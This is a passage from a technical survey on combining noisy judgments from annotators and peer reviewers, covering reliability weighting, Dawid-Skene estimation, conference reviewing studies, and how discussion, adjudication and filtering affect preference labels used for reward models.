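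## Giving more weight to more reliable judges

A plain average gives a careful expert and a distracted novice equal weight. Giving the more accurate judge more weight can improve the result, but it requires estimating each judge's accuracy without knowing the right answers.

### The best weights

Suppose each judge's score is the item's quality plus an independent error that averages zero, and judge $j$'s error has variance $\sigma_j^2$. A weighted average whose weights $w_j$ add up to 1 has error variance $\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2$. To minimise it, take

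$$\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2-\lambda\Big(\sum_j w_j-1\Big)$$

and set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero. This gives $2w_j\sigma_j^2=\lambda$, so each weight is proportional to the inverse of that judge's error variance:

$$w_j=\frac{1/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2},\qquad \text{error variance}=\frac{1}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}.$$

If three judges' errors have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, the plain mean of their scores has variance (1 + 1 + 4)/9 = 0.67. The best weights, 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, reduce the variance to 0.44. Dropping the third judge and averaging the other two gives 0.50, so including that judge makes the plain mean less accurate but still slightly improves the weighted mean.

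The gain can vanish when the variances are only estimates. Suppose two judges are equally good, each with an error variance of 1, and a developer estimates their variances from four items whose true quality is known. About a fifth of the time, one judge's estimated variance will be more than four times the other's. Weighting by these estimates gives an average error variance of 0.60, against 0.50 for the plain mean. With 100 items per judge, the weighted figure falls to 0.505. Shrinking the estimated variances helps too.

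### Estimating reliability without the right answers

Agreement among three judges is enough to estimate how accurate each one is. Suppose one answer in every pair is truly better, judge $j$ picks it with probability $p_j$, and the judges err independently. Judges 1 and 2 then agree with probability $a_{12}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, which rearranges to

$$2a_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

Three judges give three such equations, and solving them for judge 1 gives

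$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, the right-hand side is 0.64. Judge 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 60% for judge 3.

The square root could also be negative. The same agreement rates would arise if the judges were right only 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes this ambiguity in models that allow for annotators who systematically reverse their labels. To resolve it, the analyst has to assume that judges mostly do better than chance.

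The standard general method comes from the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, who published it in 1979. It handles more than two labels and doesn't need every judge to label every item. Each judge has a confusion matrix, in which $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$. The algorithm alternates between guessing the true labels and estimating the matrices:

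1. For each item, treat the majority label as true, breaking ties at random. Write $\gamma_{it}$ for the probability that item $i$'s true label is $t$, so at this point every $\gamma_{it}$ is 0 or 1.
2. Estimate each judge's confusion matrix, and the share $\pi_t$ of the $N$ items with each true label:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i\gamma_{it}},\qquad \pi_t=\frac1N\sum_i\gamma_{it},$$

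where $y_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s label for item $i$, and the sums for $C^{(j)}$ cover only the items that judge $j$ labelled.

3. Use these estimates to update the probabilities of the true labels:

$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s}\pi_{s}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,y_{ij}}}.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) recommends starting from the majority vote because the algorithm has difficulty converging if every label starts equally likely. It stops the algorithm when the shares $\pi_t$ change by less than 0.0001. *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives a version for yes-or-no verdicts by AI judges. This version starts with random accuracies between 50% and 100%, which assumes that judges do better than chance.

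With step 3, the minority's choice can win. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds for B are (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 4 to 1.

The method doesn't account for how hard an item is. It also assumes that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. If a confidently worded false claim fools most annotators, the method will rate those annotators as reliable and the few who checked the claim as less reliable.

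### Weighting reviewers at CCN 2023

The neuroscience conference CCN 2023 was well suited to testing weighting because each abstract had about nine reviews and each reviewer scored about eight abstracts. Zahorodnii and colleagues treated the average score from all of an abstract's reviewers as its true quality. They measured each reviewer's mean squared deviation from that average on other abstracts and weighted the reviewer by its inverse. On withheld abstracts, weighting reduced the squared error of the combined score by about 16%, from 0.055 with plain averaging to 0.046.

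Weighting reviewers by the scores of their own submissions worked less well than weighting them by their reviewing record. It left the error at 0.055, and those scores were unrelated to how closely reviewers predicted the community average (a correlation of −0.02 across 539 reviewers). Reviewers whose own work scored in the middle of the range did best, but nobody has checked that pattern at another conference.

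Zahorodnii and colleagues simulated a conference and found that weighting reviewers by their past deviations did worse than plain averaging with three reviews per paper, slightly better with around nine, and clearly better with 20. Most preference datasets with repeated labels have three to five labels per pair, though their annotators may have much longer records of past judgments than reviewers do.

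### Consensus as the truth

Zahorodnii and colleagues measured how far each reviewer's score was from the average of the other reviewers' scores, so nobody got credit for agreeing with themselves. But the method still rewards people for predicting what others will say. If most reviewers are too impressed by long proofs, a reviewer who isn't will look unreliable.

Squared deviation also rewards giving scores close to the average. Two CCN reviewers' scores for the same abstract correlated at 0.161, so in the simple score model quality accounts for about 16% of the variance in scores, and offsets and error account for the other 84%. A reviewer who read nothing and gave every abstract the conference's average score would have a squared deviation of about 0.27 from the mean of eight other reviewers (0.16 for quality plus 0.84/8 for noise in the mean), while a typical reviewer's would be about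 0.94. The reviewer who read nothing would therefore get three and a half times the weight.

Some of the improvement at CCN could therefore come from favouring people who score near the middle, which lowers squared error without helping to tell good abstracts from bad ones. Comparing the weighted scores with plain averages pulled towards the overall mean would show how much of the improvement comes from this. The measure also penalises consistently strict reviewers, whose scores would be useful once corrected for their strictness. Zahorodnii and colleagues warn against naive use on a reviewing platform, because reviewers would learn to copy the popular score.

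### Asking judges how sure they are

Weighting judges by their self-reported confidence doesn't require a track record. At ICLR 2023, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.24 when they rated their confidence 2 out of 5 to 0.49 when they rated it 5. If paper quality varied equally in both groups, the reviewers with confidence 5 had about a third of the error variance of those with confidence 2 and deserved about three times the weight.

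However, the benefit is limited because only 10% of reviewers gave the top rating. If a paper has one such review and three ordinary ones, ideal weights would lower the error variance of its mean score by only about 5%, based on the ICLR correlations.

Weighting reviews by confidence would also tend to push papers' scores down, because more confident reviewers gave slightly lower scores across 14,359 ICLR 2023 reviews (a correlation of −0.115). Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, likewise found that higher confidence went with rejection. They also found that confident reviewers hedged less in their written comments, and took this as a sign that the assessments are reliable. The reduced hedging shows that reviewers report their confidence sincerely, but they can still be wrong about the paper.

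*Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) reports that more confident reviewers gave fewer borderline scores, and that the conference had computed a closer match between their expertise and the papers they reviewed. It calls the decisive scores more informative, but that is true only if they are also more accurate.

Preference annotators are far more sure of themselves. In MultiPref, they called themselves "absolutely confident" in 69% of annotations and "fairly confident" in another 27%, although their agreement was low. Because nearly all the ratings are at the top of the scale, they can identify only a few weak labels. Confidence ratings from AI judges may be even less useful. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), each of three AI models gave nearly the same confidence for every essay it marked, and for two of them higher confidence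 went with slightly larger errors.

### Rating the reviews

A conference can have other people rate each reviewer's reviews instead of asking reviewers about themselves. In Zahorodnii and colleagues' simulation, using these ratings worked better than using past deviations when each paper had only three reviews. They grouped reviewers whose reviews got similar ratings and estimated one error variance per group, so the estimates didn't rely on any one person's short record. However, the simulated raters were noisy but unbiased.

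Goldberg and colleagues showed in a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022 that real raters are biased towards longer reviews. They took ten reviews and made a longer version of each by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the form's multiple-choice text. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 with no new content. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and area chairs who hadn't seen the originals to rate either a short or a long version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Area chairs as a group also scored the padded versions higher, by 0.39 points.

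Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors scored reviews recommending rejection of their own paper 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance, after allowing for length and for other people's ratings of the same reviews. Raters disagreed about reviews roughly as often as reviewers disagree about papers. Weighting reviewers by such ratings would give long-winded and generous reviewers more influence.

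These biases also weaken the evidence on experience. Goldberg and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2020 analysis in which area chairs rated less experienced reviewers slightly higher than more experienced ones, and an ICML 2020 study in which newly recruited and trained reviewers scored higher than the regular pool. The newcomers may have worked harder or just written more. A developer who graded annotators on their written reasons would also risk mistaking length for quality, though the trial tested only reviews of papers.

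### Annotator reliability in a reward model

The usual way to account for annotators' reliability in a reward model is to estimate each annotator's slope, which doesn't cancel when that person compares two answers. Liu and colleagues call it a rationality parameter, $\beta_j$, and multiply the reward gap by it in the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting the rewards and the $\beta_j$ together produces a form of inverse-variance weighting, because an annotator's error, measured in units of reward, has a standard deviation proportional to $1/\beta_j$. When two answers are nearly equal, the information a label gives about the gap is proportional to $\beta_j^2$, so an annotator with $\beta=2$ counts for 16 times as much as one with $\beta=0.5$. The developer also has to fix the average $\beta$, since doubling every $\beta_j$ and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

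Crowd-BT, a 2013 method described in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, instead gives each annotator a fixed probability $q_j$ of reporting the label that the Bradley-Terry model generates. The choice of model matters for easy pairs. With a reward gap of 4, an annotator with $\beta=0.5$ picks the better answer 88% of the time, while one with $q=0.75$ picks it only 74% of the time. The $\beta$ model suits annotators who struggle with close calls, while Crowd-BT suits those who sometimes click without reading.

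A single number per person can also be too crude because, as Liu and colleagues point out, someone may judge code well and medical advice badly. Some newer models let $\beta$ vary with the type of prompt, and others use $\beta$ to decide which annotator to ask. Both approaches need more labels per person.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate attentiveness for ordinary chatbot users, who rarely judge the same answers as anyone else. They have two different language models write the two answers. If attentive users would choose the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

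$$\tfrac12+\eta\,\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big).$$

A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu=0.6$, or mostly guessing ($\eta=0.2$) with $\mu=1$. Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it by having experts label a few dozen samples. They report that filtering users this way improves the trained language model. But with $\mu=0.6$, the method needs about 100 choices from a fully attentive user before their expected result is two standard deviations away from a coin-flipper's. The method would also class someone who likes the weaker model's shorter answers as inattentive.

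### A test on preference data

The most direct test comes from *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), applies the Dawid-Skene algorithm to preference labels of A, B or tie. RGPO drops the pairs that the algorithm classifies as ties, then gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

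They tested it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and with two variants, SimPO and IPO. The baselines used the same annotations but counted all annotators equally. The table gives win rates, adjusted for answer length, against a version of GPT-4 on the automatic benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Before this training, the Llama model scored 30.3% and the Qwen model 49.1%.

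| Dataset and training method | Llama-3-8B, equal weights | Llama-3-8B, RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B, equal weights | Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| *HelpSteer2*, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| *HelpSteer2*, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
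| *HelpSteer2*, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

RGPO did better in all twelve comparisons here and in ten of twelve on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions. Most gains were a few points or less. The largest came with SimPO on *HelpSteer2*, where training with equal weights had made both models much worse. Every Qwen model trained on that dataset did worse on AlpacaEval 2 than before training, with or without RGPO, though four of the six improved on Arena-Hard.

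It's less clear that the gains came from finding reliable annotators. RGPO labeled 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary averaging, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Simply dropping the pairs that annotators were most divided on might have helped as much. Huang and colleagues found that RGPO did better than filtering by annotators' stated confidence, but that filter removed only 4% of annotations. A fair control would remove as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing them by vote count alone.

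The *HelpSteer2* results also point to something other than individual reliability, because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues instead treated each annotation's position in the record as if it were a person, so six "annotators" stood in for about 1,000 people.

The extra weighting in training is mild. With the default setting, an evenly split pair gets a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous one gets 0.88. Removing the weighting lowered DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 by less than a point, while replacing the Dawid-Skene labels with ordinary averages lowered it by 2.5 points.

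The reliability score averages an annotator's accuracy on three kinds of pairs, those where A is truly better, those where B is, and those where the two tie. Someone who never calls a tie therefore can't score above 0.67, even if they always find the better answer. The average MultiPref score was 0.65. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had given very few labels, which is the problem shrinkage is meant to address.

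### When the unreliable judge is a dissenter

Every method that learns reliability from agreement will rate people as less reliable if they consistently want something different. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators always prefer the long answer, 30% always prefer the short one, and three annotators label each pair. The short answer gets 30% of the individual labels but wins only 22% of majority votes. If the Dawid-Skene algorithm starts from those majority votes, it estimates that members of the minority are right about 51% of the time in the first round, about 9% in the second, and soon never. It then treats their vote for a short answer as evidence for the long one, so even when three of them label the same pair, it records the long answer as the better one.

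Real minorities usually disagree with the majority on only some questions, so the algorithm wouldn't reverse their votes. But it would still give them less weight on every question, including factual ones where they are as careful as anyone else.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well such methods find people who don't do the task properly. They used safety ratings by 123 annotators and a survey of 207 crowd workers. The makers of both datasets had identified these "spammers" through quality checks. The researchers ranked people separately by agreement with others, by a measure called CrowdTruth, and by MACE, a relative of Dawid-Skene that estimates how often each person answers without trying. Removing the lowest-ranked 2–4% worked best. Beyond about 5%, every method moved the average labels further from those of the genuine annotators.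 On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than assuming there were no spammers.

Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to be less random than honest people, because they repeated one answer. In simulations, all the detection methods caught people who clicked at random but mostly missed those who always gave the most common answer. These were ratings and survey questions, not comparisons. In preference data, randomizing the left-right order would expose someone who always clicks the left-hand answer, but not someone who always clicks the longer one.

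Asking annotators the same questions again can separate carelessness from dissent because it compares their answers only with their own earlier ones. A short test would often be enough. An annotator who slips on 30% of pairs has less than a 1% chance of repeating all of their choices on ten pairs, while a steady dissenter would repeat every one. A developer could then weight annotators by self-consistency without penalizing minority views, though whether this would improve a reward model is still an open question. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency, so there is no easy way to screen for it in advance.

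When the data has no repeat judgments, a model can allow for more than one right answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE so that each group of annotators has its own true label for every item. An annotator either gives their group's label or, with a probability that differs from person to person, answers carelessly. The model therefore treats a minority member who always gives the minority's answer as careful.

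The simulation used 150 annotators, split 80–20 into a majority and a minority, with five labels on each of 500 items. The model's estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It recovered the minority's labels less well than the majority's, since an average item had only one label from the minority. It also overestimated disagreement when there was little and underestimated it when there was a lot. The simulation followed the model's assumptions, including that everyone in a group agrees and that the groups are known, so the results are probably close to a best case.

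Identifying the groups may be the hardest part. Demographic traits barely predicted how PRISM annotators used the rating scale, and they may not predict preferences any better. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree with each other, and *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) trains a model to predict each annotator's labels as a separate task. Both methods keep disagreement in the data, but a model trained to predict a careless annotator's labels will partly learn that annotator's mistakes.

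*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal the mix of preferences in a population, and that annotators would have to rank three or more answers. This claim can't be true of every dataset that records which labels came from the same person. In the 70–30 example, ten linked comparisons per person would immediately show two groups, while ten times as many anonymous labels would still show only a 70% preference for long answers.

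## Discussion, adjudication and consensus

Conferences and grant agencies more often try to settle disagreements by discussion than by weighting, and reviewers' scores usually agree better afterwards. But reviewers on one panel can come to agree with each other without agreeing any better with a separate panel or judging the paper more accurately.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose quality has variance $V_f$, each of $k$ reviewers makes an independent error with variance $V_e$, and in discussion everyone moves a share $s$ of the way towards the panel's average. The correlation between two reviewers on the panel becomes

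$$\rho_{\text{within}}=\frac{V_f+(2s-s^2)V_e/k}{V_f+(2s-s^2)V_e/k+(1-s)^2V_e},$$

while the correlation between the averages of two separate panels is still the reliability of an average, $V_f/(V_f+V_e/k)$, which doesn't depend on $s$. With $V_f=1$, $V_e=4$ and three reviewers who each move halfway, the correlation within the panel jumps from 0.20 to 0.67. The correlation between panels stays at 0.43, because no panel's average has changed.

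### Before and after discussion at ICLR and NeurIPS

At ICLR 2025, excluding withdrawn papers, two reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.15 before rebuttal and discussion and at 0.33 afterwards. Arbuzov and colleagues identified which rating changes produced the increase. Reviewers left 69% of ratings unchanged, raised 30% and lowered 1.5%. They raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other ratings, but lowered 5% of those at least 2.5 points above. Updating only the ratings at least 1.5 points below the others, about 18% of the total, raises the correlation to 0.29.

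This differs from the calculation above, in which reviewers move toward each other's scores. The variance among reviews of the same paper fell only from 2.12 to 1.81, while the variance between papers rose from 0.37 to 0.90. This was mostly because reviewers raised their scores for papers that ICLR accepted. A good rebuttal may have convinced them, or they may have seen that the paper would be accepted and stopped objecting. The records don't show whether reviewers raised their scores before or after the decision.

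If the whole increase reflected the papers' quality, separate panels should also agree much better after discussion. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the averages of two panels of four would correlate at 0.41 before discussion and 0.66 after. ICLR has no duplicate committees to test this, but NeurIPS 2021 had two, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found that their average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. With 882 papers, each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so there was little or no gain. Some authors answered one committee more carefully than the other, which may have hidden a small gain.

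### Replaying the changes without new information

Neither correlation shows whether discussion leads to better choices, because nobody knows which papers are really best. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore simulated a conference in which reviewers change their scores as often as real ones do but learn nothing about the papers. For 2025, the replay has four steps:

1. Fit the model of first-round scores to the 8,541 papers that reached a decision and had at least three reviews with both scores on record.
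2. Simulate 40,000 papers of known quality and draw independent first-round ratings for each.
3. For every simulated rating, pick a random real review that started with the same rating and was about as far from the paper's other ratings. Copy that review's final rating.
4. Select the top 32% of papers by average rating, before and after the changes, and count how many belong in the top 32% by quality.

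The correlation between reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The changes replaced about a fifth of the selected papers. Of the papers added, 32.5% belonged, compared with 49.5% of those removed. In the 2024 data, the share of selected papers that belonged fell by a similar amount, from 62.8% to 59.6%.

Selection gets worse because a low rating is evidence against a paper, though weak, and the replay erases some of that evidence at random. For example, a paper rated 3, 6 and 6 averages 5.00 and ranks below one rated 5, 5 and 6, which averages 5.33. If the reviewer who gave the 3 moves up to 6, the first paper's average rises to 6.00 and it takes the lead, although nobody has learned anything about either paper.

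The replay can't measure what real rebuttals contribute, because its third step removes any link between a score change and the paper's quality. A real reviewer might raise a score of 3 because the authors showed that a proof was correct after all. Reviewers would have to learn enough from real discussions to outweigh the 3.6-point loss, and public scores can't show whether they do. The fact that nearly all the changes were upward doesn't help either, since authors use rebuttals only to argue for their paper.

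Arbuzov and colleagues cite Louis and colleagues (2026), who found that reviewers raised 27.0% of ratings when the authors replied and 2.7% when they didn't. Replies may persuade reviewers or wear them down, but authors with hopeless reviews may also be less likely to reply. The replay also reproduces only about three fifths of the real increase in agreement. For the rest, the scores for the same paper must have moved together more than their starting values would predict. That could happen because the reviewers all found the same reply convincing or because they followed each other.

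### Grant panels

Grant agencies have tested discussion more directly, by having several panels judge the same applications. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which reviewed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland for health research. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports a reliability of about 0.23 for that study, and panel discussion didn't improve it.

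Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, also recorded the discussions. They recruited 42 experienced US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewers for four panels, which drew on a shared pool of 25 real applications. Three reviewers on a panel scored each application in advance, and the panel then discussed the half with the best preliminary scores. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

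| Scores | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| The whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

The rise within panels is large and happened in all four. The fall between panels is much less certain. The 0.231 covers all the applications, but only the ones that panels discussed have final scores, and judges find it harder to agree on the order of items that are all fairly good. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) gives a similar warning about a mock review of top-quality proposals that reported a reliability of zero.

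A fairer comparison uses the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. For these, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after, on a nine-point scale (p = 0.051). But a panel discussed an application only if its own preliminary scores were good, which kept the starting averages artificially close. The study is therefore good evidence that members of a panel can come to agree with each other without panels agreeing more with other panels, but weak evidence that discussion drives panels apart.

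The recordings suggest that each panel worked out its own meaning for the scores. In one case, three reviewers had settled on a 4, on a scale where 1 is best. The chairperson remarked that 4 was "a very high score" given the concerns they had raised, and all three changed to 5. Another chairperson might have let the 4s stand. Of the four panels, this one had the most favourable average before discussion and the least favourable afterwards. That looks like an offset shared by a whole panel, but it isn't proof, because the panels discussed partly different applications.

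Discussion doesn't change many outcomes. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. Some panels have little disagreement to resolve. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, reviewers' independent scores agreed closely before they met.

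### Whether the first speaker sways the group

Reviewers might also agree because they follow whoever speaks first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested this on 1,544 ICML 2020 papers that seemed borderline. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join. For the other half, they reversed the order. Not everyone complied, but the reviewers who started the discussions had given an average initial score of 4.03 in the positive-first group and 2.76 in the negative-first group, on a six-point scale.

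ICML accepted 21% of papers in the positive-first group and 25% in the negative-first group (p = 0.12). If people had followed the first speaker, the positive-first group would have had the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances in that group to 1 point more, so any advantage from a positive start was probably tiny. Scores moved closer together by about the same amount in both groups and the average score hardly changed, so reviewers converged on the average of their initial opinions, whoever spoke first.

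Earlier experiments found that a group's first proposal strongly predicted its decision, but in some of them the first speakers had chosen to go first, and assertive people may dominate a discussion whether or not they speak first. The ICML reviewers had written full reviews before the discussion began, so the trial doesn't cover annotators who hear a colleague's opinion before forming their own. Those annotators could be much easier to sway.

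Stelmakh and colleagues also describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers discussed the quality of medical care. After the discussion, the two members of a pair agreed more with each other, but agreement between reviewers from different pairs did not increase.

### Reconciling annotators' labels

Developers of reward models have several ways to turn conflicting labels into one.

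| Method | What the final dataset keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The more popular answer | How close the vote was, how strongly people felt and who dissented |
| Senior adjudicator | One experienced person's choice | The annotators' own views of disputed pairs |
| Showing annotators each other's reasons | Revised choices, and any written reasons | The independence of the labels |
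| Rewriting the guidelines and relabelling | Labels that follow one explicit standard | Comparability with older labels, and any preference the new standard rules out |
| Discarding disputed pairs | Pairs on which people agreed | All trace of what divided people |

A majority vote leaves the annotators independent, so their individual mistakes can cancel out. But a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label, and reward models trained on such labels are as confident about pairs that split the annotators as about pairs they agreed on.

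An adjudicator is good value when one answer really is better. Suppose two annotators are each right 80% of the time and a senior colleague decides whenever they disagree, which is on 32% of pairs. If the colleague is also right 80% of the time, the final label is right with probability

$$0.64+0.32\times0.8=0.896.$$

Having an adjudicator decide only the pairs on which two annotators disagree is as accurate as a majority vote of three annotators and takes 23% fewer judgments. But the adjudicator never sees the 4% of pairs on which both annotators made the same mistake.

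Adjudication works badly for differences in taste. With the earlier 70–30 split between people who prefer long and short answers, two random annotators disagree on 42% of pairs. If the adjudicator likes long answers, 91% of the final labels will favour them, compared with 49% if the adjudicator likes short ones. A developer can check for this by having two adjudicators separately decide some of the same disputed pairs.

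Simulating the discussion with AI models may be cheap, but the models can agree on a wrong answer. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers gave two copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, the labels that two human experts had originally chosen and had the copies debate each disagreement. The copies reached the experts' eventual consensus only about half the time. When the copies chose the starting labels themselves, they disagreed on 110 of 825 items and resolved 100 of those by debate, but accuracy on the 110 was 21.8%. A newer model might do better.

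Experiments in which annotators see other people's reasoning have the same difficulty, and none of them used preference labels. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), people looked for sponsored posts on social media, and some of these people saw explanations written by ChatGPT. Those who saw explanations agreed more on every measure, but accuracy on posts that disclosed their sponsorship improved by only 3.45%. When all annotators read explanations from the same source, a mistake in the explanations can lead them all to the same wrong answer.

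In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of conversations about chess puzzles, 12 trainee annotators agreed with reference labels 65.4% of the time at first, and 92.3% of the time after seeing the reference and revising their work. The researchers warn that the higher figure measures how the annotators responded to the reference, not how reliably they label on their own. Weber-Genzel and colleagues avoided this problem in their two-round study by keeping the independent first labels.

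### Rewriting the guidelines

Discussion can also produce better instructions. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a workflow in which annotators first rate every item in a way that separates their own uncertainty from their disagreement with others. If they are individually unsure, the organisers add context to the item. If they are sure but disagree, a new group rates the item, discusses it and writes a guideline for similar cases.

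The new guidelines reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth of items by 22.2% for ratings of word similarity and by 11.2% for ratings of toxicity in online comments. Items chosen for extreme disagreement tend to look less extreme when measured again, even if the guidelines stay the same, so a developer who tries this should also have other annotators rate the same items again under the old guidelines. Adding context to every item raised disagreement by 2.06% and 3.54%. Perhaps people who understood an item better also became surer of opposite views.

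Less disagreement is clearly an improvement when the instructions define a right answer. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) had 75 public health professors score short proposal descriptions, each matching a particular point on the NIH scale. A training video on the scale raised both their agreement and the share of correct scores. The closest equivalent for preference data would be a rule such as "prefer the answer without factual errors". A rule such as "prefer the shorter answer" would also raise agreement, but by replacing the annotators' taste with the rule writer's.

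### Discarding disputed pairs

The simplest way to raise agreement is to drop the samples on which annotators disagree. The public release of *HelpSteer2*, with about 10,000 pairs, left out samples with high disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* had to restore them to study why annotators disagreed, which brought the total to about 12,000.

Deletion also makes some of the remaining labels look more certain than they are. Suppose that on 80% of pairs one answer is clearly better and each annotator picks it 90% of the time, while the other 20% are coin tosses. If three annotators label every pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, 73% of the clear pairs survive, but so do 25% of the coin tosses. About 8% of the remaining pairs are then coin tosses that look like unanimous preferences.

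Dropping near ties may still do little harm, since their labels carry little information about which answer is better. Dropping pairs on which people firmly disagree is riskier. Many of these pairs concern when to refuse a request or how much detail to give, and a reward model trained on few of them will still score answers to such prompts, by extrapolating from pairs on which everyone agreed. Chen and Zhang warn that dropping items can introduce biases that later users of a dataset overlook. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends that dataset makers document any filtering of annotators. A count of discarded pairs by type of prompt would be just as useful.

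### Keeping the first labels

A developer who stores each annotator's first, independent label can still apply any of these methods later. The first labels can't be recovered if only the consensus is kept. Peer review research has already run into this problem because OpenReview, the website that hosts ICLR's reviews, overwrites earlier scores. Huang had to work with the final scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues could study the first round only because other people had saved copies in time.

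Statistical methods for combining judges need the labels given before discussion because they assume independent errors. In the calculation at the start of this section, reviewers' scores correlate at 0.67 after discussion. From that correlation, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.86 for the panel's average, twice the true figure of 0.43. The Dawid-Skene algorithm would similarly overestimate the reliability of three annotators who settled on one answer through discussion, because it would treat their labels as independent.

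Labels collected before discussion are also the only good record of how each person weighed the criteria. In *NIH peer review*, a study of racial disparities in grant scores, only 43% of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion also changed their scores on the individual criteria. The researchers conclude that final scores are unsuitable for studying how reviewers combine criteria into an overall judgment. The same mismatch would arise if annotators revised an overall preference but not their ratings for helpfulness or accuracy.

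It costs little to store the original choice, its strength, any written reason, the annotator's identifier and the version of the guidelines, with any revised label in a separate field. The developer can then extend the two-panel audit to test whether discussion is worth paying for, by having each panel discuss its disagreements after its members have labelled alone. If discussion corrects mistakes, the two panels' revised labels should match each other more often than their first labels did. Including a few pairs in which one answer contains a planted error would also test accuracy. None of the studies above ran this test with preference data. If agreement rose only within each panel, the money would probably be better spent on labelling more pairs.

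## Getting honest and careful judgments

Statistical corrections start from the labels people gave, and some labels don't reflect a judgment. If 30% of clicks are random, a 20-point lead for one answer shrinks to 14 points, and the developer needs about twice as many labels to measure it equally well. No weighting scheme can recover what the annotators who clicked at random would have thought if they had read the answers. Lies are even harder to deal with, because an annotator who misreports to steer the model produces the same labels as someone who sincerely holds that view, and can repeat them when the developer asks again.

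The alternative is to give people a reason to be honest and careful. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules under which self-interested people do best by telling the truth.

### Authors who rank their own papers

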